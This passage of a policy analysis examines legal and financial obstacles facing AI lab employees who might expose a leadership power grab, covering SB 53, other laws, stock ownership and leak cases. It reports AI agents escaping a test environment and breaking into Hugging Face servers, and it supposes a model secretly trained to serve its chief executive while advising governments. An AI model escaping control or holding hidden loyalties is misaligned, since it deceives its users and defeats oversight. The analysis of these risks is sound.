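Several leading labs have their headquarters in California, so that state's law matters most. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are disclosing a breach of a statute or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also covers one kind of danger, which is danger to staff. Employees can report unsafe working conditions, according to a notice from CSUDH, a Californian state university.

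The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added protections in September 2025 for people who work on the most powerful AI models. For the first time, some lab employees in the state could be protected for reporting certain public dangers without pointing to a violation of the law. How much this would help against a power grab depends on which employees and dangers the bill covers.

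### The engineer and the order

Suppose an engineer at a Californian lab learns that the chief executive has told a colleague to train the next model to quietly favour the chief executive's interests when it advises government ministers or companies. The lab has not released the model yet, and nobody has been harmed.

Section 1102.5 would protect the engineer, as an employee, for reporting a violation of any law, including SB 53. It probably would not protect a contractor doing the same work, although *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, suggests that some full-time contractors might persuade a court to treat them as employees.

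To be protected for reporting a danger when nobody has broken the law, the engineer would also have to be a "covered employee". SB 53 defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and killing someone. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who prepares training data might not. On a broad reading, the definition could include everyone who works on information security. LawAI expects that a court may have to settle who is covered.

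The order probably breaks no law. A company can generally decide what its model recommends, much as a newspaper's owner can decide which candidate it endorses. A chief executive who used the company's most valuable asset for personal benefit might breach a duty to the company, but that duty comes largely from court decisions, and section 1102.5 covers statutes and regulations.

The engineer would therefore have to argue that the order was dangerous. SB 53 counts only a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

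- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A chief executive's plot fits this list badly because a human is directing it. LawAI points out that the definition leaves out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a person tells a model to commit, no matter how large. If a swarm of drones escaped everyone's control and killed a hundred officials, that would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. If the chief executive ordered the same attack, it would not, unless the drones carried one of the listed weapons. (An employee could still report a planned murder as an ordinary crime.)

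The engineer's best argument is that a model working for a ministry while secretly serving its maker would be evading its user's control. The definition's wording seems to allow this, although LawAI understands it to cover only weapons and loss of control. Even if a court accepted this argument, the engineer would need to show a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A quiet takeover might kill nobody, and the loss of self-government is not damage to property.

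SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The imaginary lab that ran pensions and military supplies for the government might be able to use either provision against an employee.

### Who can hear the report, and what happens next

Californian law protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety organisations. Tyler Shultz wrote to regulators, the kind of recipient the law recognises, but he also helped a newspaper reporter, which the law would not cover.

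Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. That exclusion is a good safeguard when the accused is the chief executive, who would otherwise read the complaint. But because reports are shared quarterly, a six-month plot could be half over before the directors hear of it.

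A covered employee can use the channel with only a good-faith belief that something is wrong, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone who met only the lower standard and then lost their anonymity might have no claim under that part of the law. Employees who see an early, ambiguous sign of a plot are the most likely to meet only the lower standard.

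A report to the attorney general may achieve little, too. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public may never hear of them.

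If the lab punished the engineer for a protected report, the state could fine it up to $10,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for other violations, such as making false statements about safety.

The possibility of a lawsuit is a better deterrent than the fine. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that an employee who wins can also recover damages and legal fees. Under SB 53, a covered employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also block the punishment while the case continues.

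That burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have little way to tell which account is right.

### How lawmakers narrowed the protection

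Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected every employee, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in early September 2025 restricted protection to employees in safety roles, and the California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies were worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. These worries are reasonable when employees talk to the press, but less persuasive when employees can report outside the company only to public officials, who have to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on.

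### New York, Europe and Congress

New York already protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken the law. The state therefore relied on this protection for lab staff when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its law on powerful AI models, in December 2025. According to LawAI, the protection also covers contractors and serious harm to even one person. It would suit the engineer better than SB 53, but the engineer would have to work in New York and describe a biased model as a danger to health or safety.

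From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. These rules are far better suited to exposing a fast-moving plot than California's are. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and an engineer in San Francisco would find it hard to enforce European rights against an American employer.

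The broadest American proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report any breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. An employee who won a case would get their job back and twice the lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights, which matters to staff whose contracts put their shares at risk.

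The bill would help the engineer more than SB 53 does, because a model with a secret loyalty is an obvious danger to national security if the government relies on it. LawAI considers the protection for reporting dangers that break no law to be the bill's most important feature. The engineer would still have to explain why the danger was specific while the model had no users. If the engineer was fired, the Department of Labor would have 180 days, about the length of a six-month plot, to decide the case before the engineer could go to court.

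Congress has been slow to act on it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same text, but it had not become law by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups still listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved Congress's attention. By early December, attention had moved to three broader bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of these would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's protections would survive.

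| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Does it cover going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Only unsafe working conditions | No |
| California, SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Only catastrophic risks of the listed kinds | No |
| New York labour law | Employees and contractors | Yes, dangers to public health or safety | No |
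| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors and others | Generally no | In some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, including dangers to national security | No |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how much depends on who hears a concern. In July, several of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

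On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

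All three described the reasons OpenAI had given them. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email.

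Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article about OpenAI's newest model, or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and that he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

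Wang was given access to the executive's email for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished people for doing their jobs or had good reason to distrust them.

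The people OpenAI fired probably don't qualify as whistleblowers under the law, although Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though the company was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that Californian law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that disclosures to outside safety organisations are "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that they probably shouldn't be. Bullock wrote this before the three published their letter. He added that the dismissals could still be wrong, and reserved judgement until more facts came out.

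There is a good argument for Bullock's position. If the law protected every disclosure to a private group, employees could give a company's most dangerous secrets to anyone who claimed to care about safety. But the three researchers were not asking for a right to leak. They say OpenAI had authorised them to talk to outsiders and then changed its mind about how much they should say. Whistleblower law does little for employees in that position, because it is written for people who report on their company, not for people who cooperate with an evaluator the company chose.

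This makes outside evaluators a weaker replacement for the human witnesses that automation removes. Evaluators learn most from employees who talk to them freely, and a company can dismiss those employees without breaking whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluators either. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect, but an employee who read about the case might well say less to METR.

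An employee with the same worries could have taken them to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with much better legal protection than in a conversation with METR. That same week, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity risks from its models, and Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation.

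### Wouldn't a plot break some other law?

The lack of a law against power grabs may matter less than all this suggests. An attempt to take over a country would probably break many other laws, and an employee needs to report a breach of only one. Frances Haugen, for example, complained to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors. Staff at a listed AI company could do the same, since federal law may protect people who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

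The engineer's case could go through several stages, and the legal position would improve at most of them.

| Stage | Laws it would probably break | Who could report it with protection in California? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive gives the order | Perhaps none | Perhaps nobody |
| Staff bypass a safeguard that the lab has promised to follow | SB 53 | Any employee |
| The lab sells the model as impartial | Laws against deceiving customers or investors | Any employee |
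| The model sabotages government computers | Laws against computer crime | Any employee |
| The chief executive uses force | Laws against murder and insurrection | Any employee, if independent courts still exist |

The best chance of early protection comes from the lab's own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. Suppose the engineer's lab had promised that two independent reviewers would approve every change to a model's training. If the chief executive's order bypassed them, any employee could report the breach to the attorney general without having to prove a plot or predict 50 deaths. If the lab had promised only "appropriate controls", an order from the chief executive might count as authorised.

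A lab's false statements could also break the law long before anyone seized power. SB 53 forbids developers to mislead people about catastrophic risks, and it forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their framework. A lab could break this rule by claiming to monitor all internal use while its executives kept no records. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so whether the lab broke it could be disputed if the staff who wrote the statement didn't know what the executives were doing.

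How much time an employee would have to report a plot with legal protection depends on the kind of plot. A secret loyalty has to spread through other people's systems, so the lab would probably be deceiving customers for months or years before it could use the loyalty to take control. An employee who discovered the deception in that period would have legal protection and time to report it. A plot based on exclusive access might not need customers. If a few executives used an unreleased model to plan a takeover, the lab might break no law, apart from violating its own framework, until the final weeks.

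Criminal law usually applies to plotters before they act. Under federal law, it is a crime for two or more people to agree to overthrow the government by force, even if they never carry out the plan. A chief executive who recruited a deputy into such a plot would therefore have committed a crime that any employee could report. But a chief executive who planned with AI systems alone could avoid committing conspiracy, because the crime requires at least two people and an AI system is not legally a person.

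A specific public framework would make up for some of that, although the lab's leaders write it and can remove a safeguard that gets in their way. SB 53 does require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Leaders who removed the two reviewers would have to tell the public or break the law, and their own employees could report the violation.

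## Will staff who own part of the lab report on it?

AI labs pay staff partly in shares, or in stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. An employee who exposed a plot by the lab's leaders would probably lose money as the share price fell, and so would most of their colleagues. The law can help a dismissed whistleblower get their job back, but it can't prevent this loss.

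### Stock options and silence in fraud cases

The best evidence that ownership keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines 663 companies whose shareholders had sued them for misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. It compares how many stock options these companies gave their rank-and-file employees with how many were given at companies that nobody had accused.

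During the misreporting, the accused companies gave these employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The accused companies had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began and granted 1.67% after it ended, according to the economics website ProMarket's report on a conference talk Call later gave in Toronto.

The study also compared accused companies where an employee blew the whistle to a regulator or the press with those where nobody did. According to a summary by Posner (2016), companies with a whistleblower had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, while the others had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. The gap was similar for options that employees had built up over the years, at 3.47% and 6.14%.

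The 78% is a difference in options, not in how likely employees were to report. In a summary in Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), Rajgopal said that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing "they observe". That claim goes further than the data, which cover companies and can't show what any employee observed.

Call and colleagues describe their evidence as circumstantial because they could not see why anyone had kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds some of the results puzzling. Company size might explain part of the gap. If smaller companies give their staff a larger percentage of the shares and also have fewer employees who could report anything, whistleblowing would be rarer at companies with generous options even if the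 options deterred nobody from reporting.

Young companies that are short of cash might both pay in options and be under more pressure to flatter their results. In a related study, *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies did more to make their profits look better when they gave ordinary staff more options, and that a shortage of cash did not explain the link. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. This suggests that options affect how employees behave, though it doesn't show that they stop people from reporting.

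The study by Call and colleagues could also understate the effect because it includes only companies that were sued. If generous stock options kept everyone quiet and no outsider noticed the fraud, the company would not be in the sample.

In an experiment described in a draft paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people how they would respond to a fraud at work. Among those with options that were about to vest, meaning that they could soon use them, people were more willing to report if their options were valuable than if they were worthless. Scheetz and colleagues think these people had something to lose and wanted to stop the damage to the company. Some may have had a worse motive, because half of the participants who held options said that after discovering a fraud they would sell their shares if they could, which is illegal.

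Owning shares might make an employee more willing to take a problem to a manager who could fix it quietly, but not to a regulator or a newspaper, because the publicity would hurt the share price. If the chief executive is the problem, a quiet report to a manager may achieve very little.

### Why a power grab could pay better than fraud

When a company exaggerates its profits, its shares are worth less than their price. Exposure reveals the loss, and an employee who keeps quiet mostly gains time to sell their shares. Silence can still pay, since about two-thirds of large corporate frauds never come out, according to an estimate by Dyck and colleagues. But even a fraud that stays hidden usually does little more than keep the share price inflated.

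A power grab could make the shares far more valuable, because leaders who controlled a government could give their company every public contract and ban its competitors.

Suppose an employee has shares worth $10 million, and exposing the company would halve their value. If the company is committing a fraud that has a two-thirds chance of never coming out, keeping quiet leaves the employee with $8.3 million on average, compared with $5 million for speaking. Suppose instead that the company's leaders are plotting a power grab that has a one-in-five chance of success. Success would multiply the value of the shares by ten, and failure would make them worthless. Keeping quiet is then worth $20 million on average. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the new rulers would still honour the shares.

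Staff might also hope for a senior post, or just for safety. An employee who hated the plan but expected it to succeed might decide it was better to be on the winning side.

Ownership can also affect people before they consider reporting anything. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted in 2017 that thoughts of financial return had influenced their negotiations with Elon Musk. An employee with $10 million in shares has a similar reason to accept an innocent explanation for missing records.

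Most people don't decide on money alone. ProMarket describes research on about 42,000 federal employees in which moral concerns mattered more than personal benefits when employees decided whether to report wrongdoing. But federal employees own no shares in their agencies, so the research can't show how much moral concerns would matter to someone with $10 million at stake.

### What lab staff own

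Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. A few very large fortunes pull that average up. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. The median employee would therefore have held roughly $10 million.

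These stakes are much larger than those in the fraud study. According to Cameron, Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91 each when the listing price was $83. Those options covered about 10% of the company, and employees held another 1.1 billion shares' worth in other forms. At the fraudulent companies where nobody blew the whistle, rank-and-file staff held options on about 6% of the company. Nobody has tested whether silence keeps increasing with stakes this large.

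Staff can't sell all of this at once. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Someone with an average holding could have sold about $4.4 million of stock on the first day, but nearly $40 million would still have depended on the share price.

OpenAI has not yet listed on the stock market, but it filed confidentially to do so in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In August, its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The company has bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued it at $852 billion. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), explains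 that company-run sales like this are the main way for staff to cash in shares before a listing. The leaders an employee might accuse therefore have a lot of control over when that employee can sell shares. Google DeepMind's staff are in a different position because its parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for years.

Official rewards for whistleblowers are unlikely to make up for losses on this scale. When the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties, it pays 10–30% of the money to the people whose information led to them. For a whistleblower to receive $44 million, the amount an average Anthropic employee held, the SEC would have to collect between about $150 million and $440 million. Call told the Toronto conference that only 0.2% of tips had led to a reward. The SEC also pays only for reports about securities violations, which a power grab might not involve until a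 late stage.

### The letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to choose between their chief executive and the board that was supposed to restrain him. The directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday without clearly explaining why. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Altman returned as chief executive late on Tuesday.

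Many of the people who signed had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, were about to buy shares from staff in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" if Altman did not return. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* was more cautious, reporting that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that it could get Altman back. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was on again after his return, and that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. If all $1 billion had gone to the 770 employees, they would have received about $1.3 million each.

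But staff had other reasons to sign. In the letter, they wrote that the board's actions had "jeopardized all this work", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that staff had thought the company would collapse without him and that many were afraid to oppose him. Wccftech, citing Business Insider interviews, reports that some employees felt pressure to sign and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), drawing on the same interviews, reports that staff disliked the idea of moving to Microsoft because of its culture and the money they might lose.

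Money was probably not the only motive, since 97% of staff signed, presumably including recent recruits with few shares to sell. The 23 who didn't sign would also have been conspicuous if Altman came back. Comparing employees with large and small holdings might have separated these explanations, but almost everyone signed, so there is very little variation to compare.

The board had given staff no evidence of wrongdoing to weigh, so the letter did not test whether they would blow the whistle. It is more worrying for what it suggests could happen after someone does. If an insider told a lab's directors about a plot and the directors dismissed the chief executive, the rest of the staff might demand within days that the chief executive be reinstated. The directors would be much more likely to withstand that pressure if they could publish the insider's evidence.

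### Daniel Kokotajlo and the price of speaking

OpenAI once tied departing employees' money to their silence. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues write that this put at risk nearly $2 million in vested shares, which he had already earned. OpenAI backed down when the press reported the terms. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

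The dispute shows that some people will risk a fortune to be able to speak, but it is much weaker evidence of how common they are. The public heard of Kokotajlo because he refused to sign, and would probably not have heard of anyone who signed and kept the promise. He also wanted to warn about AI in general, not to accuse a chief executive of a crime.

The terms damaged OpenAI once they became public, partly because journalists can report a written demand for silence much more easily than a secret plan. Leaders who wanted to keep staff quiet might do better to rely on the share price, which gives staff a reason to stay quiet without being asked.

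### Does wealth buy independence?

A rich employee can also afford to lose a job. Kokotajlo's money was at risk because it was still in OpenAI shares. Once an employee has sold some shares, the company can't take the money back without going to court. Even the $4.4 million that an average Anthropic employee could raise on the first day, before tax, would support most families for decades. With that money in hand, the employee might not have to live differently if the share price fell further.

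The most sought-after researchers are in an even stronger position. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, often with favourable vesting terms, and that their scarce skills give them a lot of influence over their employers. Curi also reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and that several current colleagues backed him. This happened in September, about ten weeks before the listing, when their shares were still hard to sell. How much any of them owned is unknown, but at least some of them spoke out despite the prospect of a record listing.

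Financial independence may lead staff to leave quietly rather than report wrongdoing. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. An employee uneasy about the chief executive could then retire, which is far more pleasant than making an accusation. Each such departure would remove a witness, and the leaders could choose the replacement.

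*Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, and that some employees are looking into donations worth millions. People who plan to give their shares away have less to lose personally by reporting on the lab, but they might find the loss harder to justify. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, $10 million in shares could save 2,000 people, and a generous employee might hesitate to risk that over a suspicion.

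A whistleblower would also put colleagues' money at risk. If exposure cut Anthropic's share price by 20% from the listing price, its staff would lose about $46 billion in total, or nearly $9 million each on average. Even a whistleblower who had sold all their shares would have to face colleagues who had not, and social pressure was already one of the most common deterrents among Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers.

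### Would the leaders keep their promises?

Owning shares gives staff a good reason to stay silent only if the plotters would honor those shares after they won. Shares have value because courts make companies respect shareholders' rights. A chief executive who had seized a state would control the courts and could cancel the shares or ignore them.

In the past, rulers had a practical reason to reward their supporters, because a dictator who cheated the army might soon need it again. A ruler benefits from keeping a promise to someone only if losing that person's help would be worse than giving up the reward. If AI could replace human supporters, as Forethought expects, losing a former employee's help would do the ruler almost no harm, so the ruler would have almost no reason to keep a promise to that employee.

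This changes the earlier example of the employee with $10 million in shares. Keeping quiet was worth $20 million on average if the new rulers were certain to honour the shares. If the chance of that is only one in ten, keeping quiet is worth $2 million, less than the $5 million the employee would have left after speaking. The two choices are worth the same if the chance is one in four. A promise of safety is no more reliable, because people who know how a ruler took power could later be a threat to that ruler.

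Staff might still trust the promise, and they might be right to. The leaders of a lab that controlled a large economy could easily afford to make a few thousand people rich, and might want to reward old friends. They might also need human help for years if AI could not yet do everything. Some employees would never think this far ahead, especially those who had worked for years under a chief executive who always paid them well.

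The plotters could avoid the problem by paying their accomplices in advance. But accomplices who had been paid could still report the plot, and a sudden payment of $50 million to a junior engineer would leave a record that an accountant might ask about.

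## Are AI lab staff readier to speak than staff in the fraud cases?

Staff at AI labs criticise their employers in public far more freely than staff at Theranos or Volkswagen did. Curi describes researchers who argue against company strategy on the social network X and sometimes get it changed. People this outspoken might also expose a power grab, even if doing so cost them a fortune in shares. But criticising a policy everyone knows about is easier than revealing a plan the chief executive wants to hide, and most of what lab staff have said in public is criticism of policy.

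### Why lab staff might speak up

The best AI researchers can easily find another job. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). By July 2026 he was working for Anthropic, a competitor. Researchers can also influence a company without leaving it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that promotes AI after some of the company's researchers openly criticised it.

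Some people who might notice a plot would find it harder than Leike to get another job. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remained unemployed. An accountant or security guard at a lab might reasonably fear the same.

Many lab staff also took their jobs partly because they worry about AI, so they are used to taking harms seriously before they happen. But this may make them less ready to speak than it seems. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance and other industries, who readily identified risks in their work but often lacked the authority or support to act on them. Staff who worry about AI escaping human control also don't necessarily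 worry about the chief executive, and some might see a powerful one who shares their fears as the best protection against a disaster.

Researchers often move between the same few companies, so someone at one lab can ask a friend at another whether an unusual order is normal. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the work to see the most serious problems. In such a small field, however, a whistleblower's next employer would probably know about the whistleblowing.

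Staff can also talk to outside evaluators, who can raise concerns themselves. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, helped test OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, before its release. He told OpenAI's board that he thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and the company then dismissed him from the project. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Labenz says that evaluators now get much better access. Koch replies that they still depend on the company to let them back in, and that it is unclear whether they can use its internal whistleblowing channels. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that talking to evaluators can be risky for staff too.

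Insiders can also get specialist help. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them question an independent expert without giving their name, their employer or any confidential information. They send the questions over Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. An engineer unsure whether an order was sinister could use the service to find out before accusing anyone. Other groups offer free lawyers and psychological counselling.

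### What insiders said in a survey

Few lab staff seem to know that this help exists. In 2025 AIWI surveyed people at the leading labs without collecting names. It sent a separate link for each company through its contacts and later invited anyone else at the labs to respond. More than 90% of respondents could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk, and none were confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

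Some 55% did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that calls on labs to publish these policies, quotes a respondent who said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers at one company automatically learned which employees had taken training on how to report a concern.

These figures are weak evidence about lab staff in general. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues, in which case most staff know even less. They may also be unhappier, which would exaggerate the distrust. Koch gave the results as percentages without saying how many people answered, and a unanimous result means little in a small survey. Even if a quarter of all staff had confidence in the government, ten randomly chosen staff would all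 lack it about one time in 18.

AIWI has since started a second survey with Coventry University. To catch impostors, the survey includes questions about the industry that lab staff should find very easy.

### From an open letter to anonymous leaks

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they complained that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation had stopped them from raising safety concerns. They asked for an anonymous way to take such concerns to a company's board, regulators and independent experts. AIWI names seven of the signatories and lists only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as a current employee.

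Daniel Kokotajlo also signed. He had risked shares that made up 85% of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. According to a forum post that AIWI cites, more than 500 former employees had already promised not to criticise the company, which he refused to do. This suggests that few people will give up a fortune just to keep the right to speak. It doesn't show that those employees would have hidden a crime, since most of them presumably had nothing terrible to report.

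Most of the leaks since then have been anonymous. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22 of them. In 16 of the 22, anonymous insiders spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of those 16 cases concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI.

Several of these leaks revealed things the companies would have preferred to keep quiet. Insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of the models instead of the ones it released. A leaked 200-page Meta document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. After journalists published it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and senators opened an investigation.

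Three of the cases involved work for the military or other parts of government. At Anthropic, for example, engineers were concerned when the Pentagon asked the company to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. These cases are closely related to a power grab, although the engineers were worried about the government rather than their own leaders. In all three cases, insiders raised concerns only after the contract or deployment was under way. That could be too late if a lab's leaders were using a government contract to gain control.

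OpenAI's security team has also made leaking riskier. A leak revealed that the team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's internal messages, emails and documents, and had used it to work out which employees had seen the information in a leaked story.

AIWI compiled the cases from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. It supports whistleblowers, so it has an interest in showing that speaking up works. Labenz, who interviewed Koch, has donated to the group and volunteered for it. AIWI reports that all six of its cases with named whistleblowers had some effect on the company. However, it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and cases that attracted no scrutiny would be hard to find. Companies have the opposite interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its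 campaign for published policies.

### Resignations and a petition

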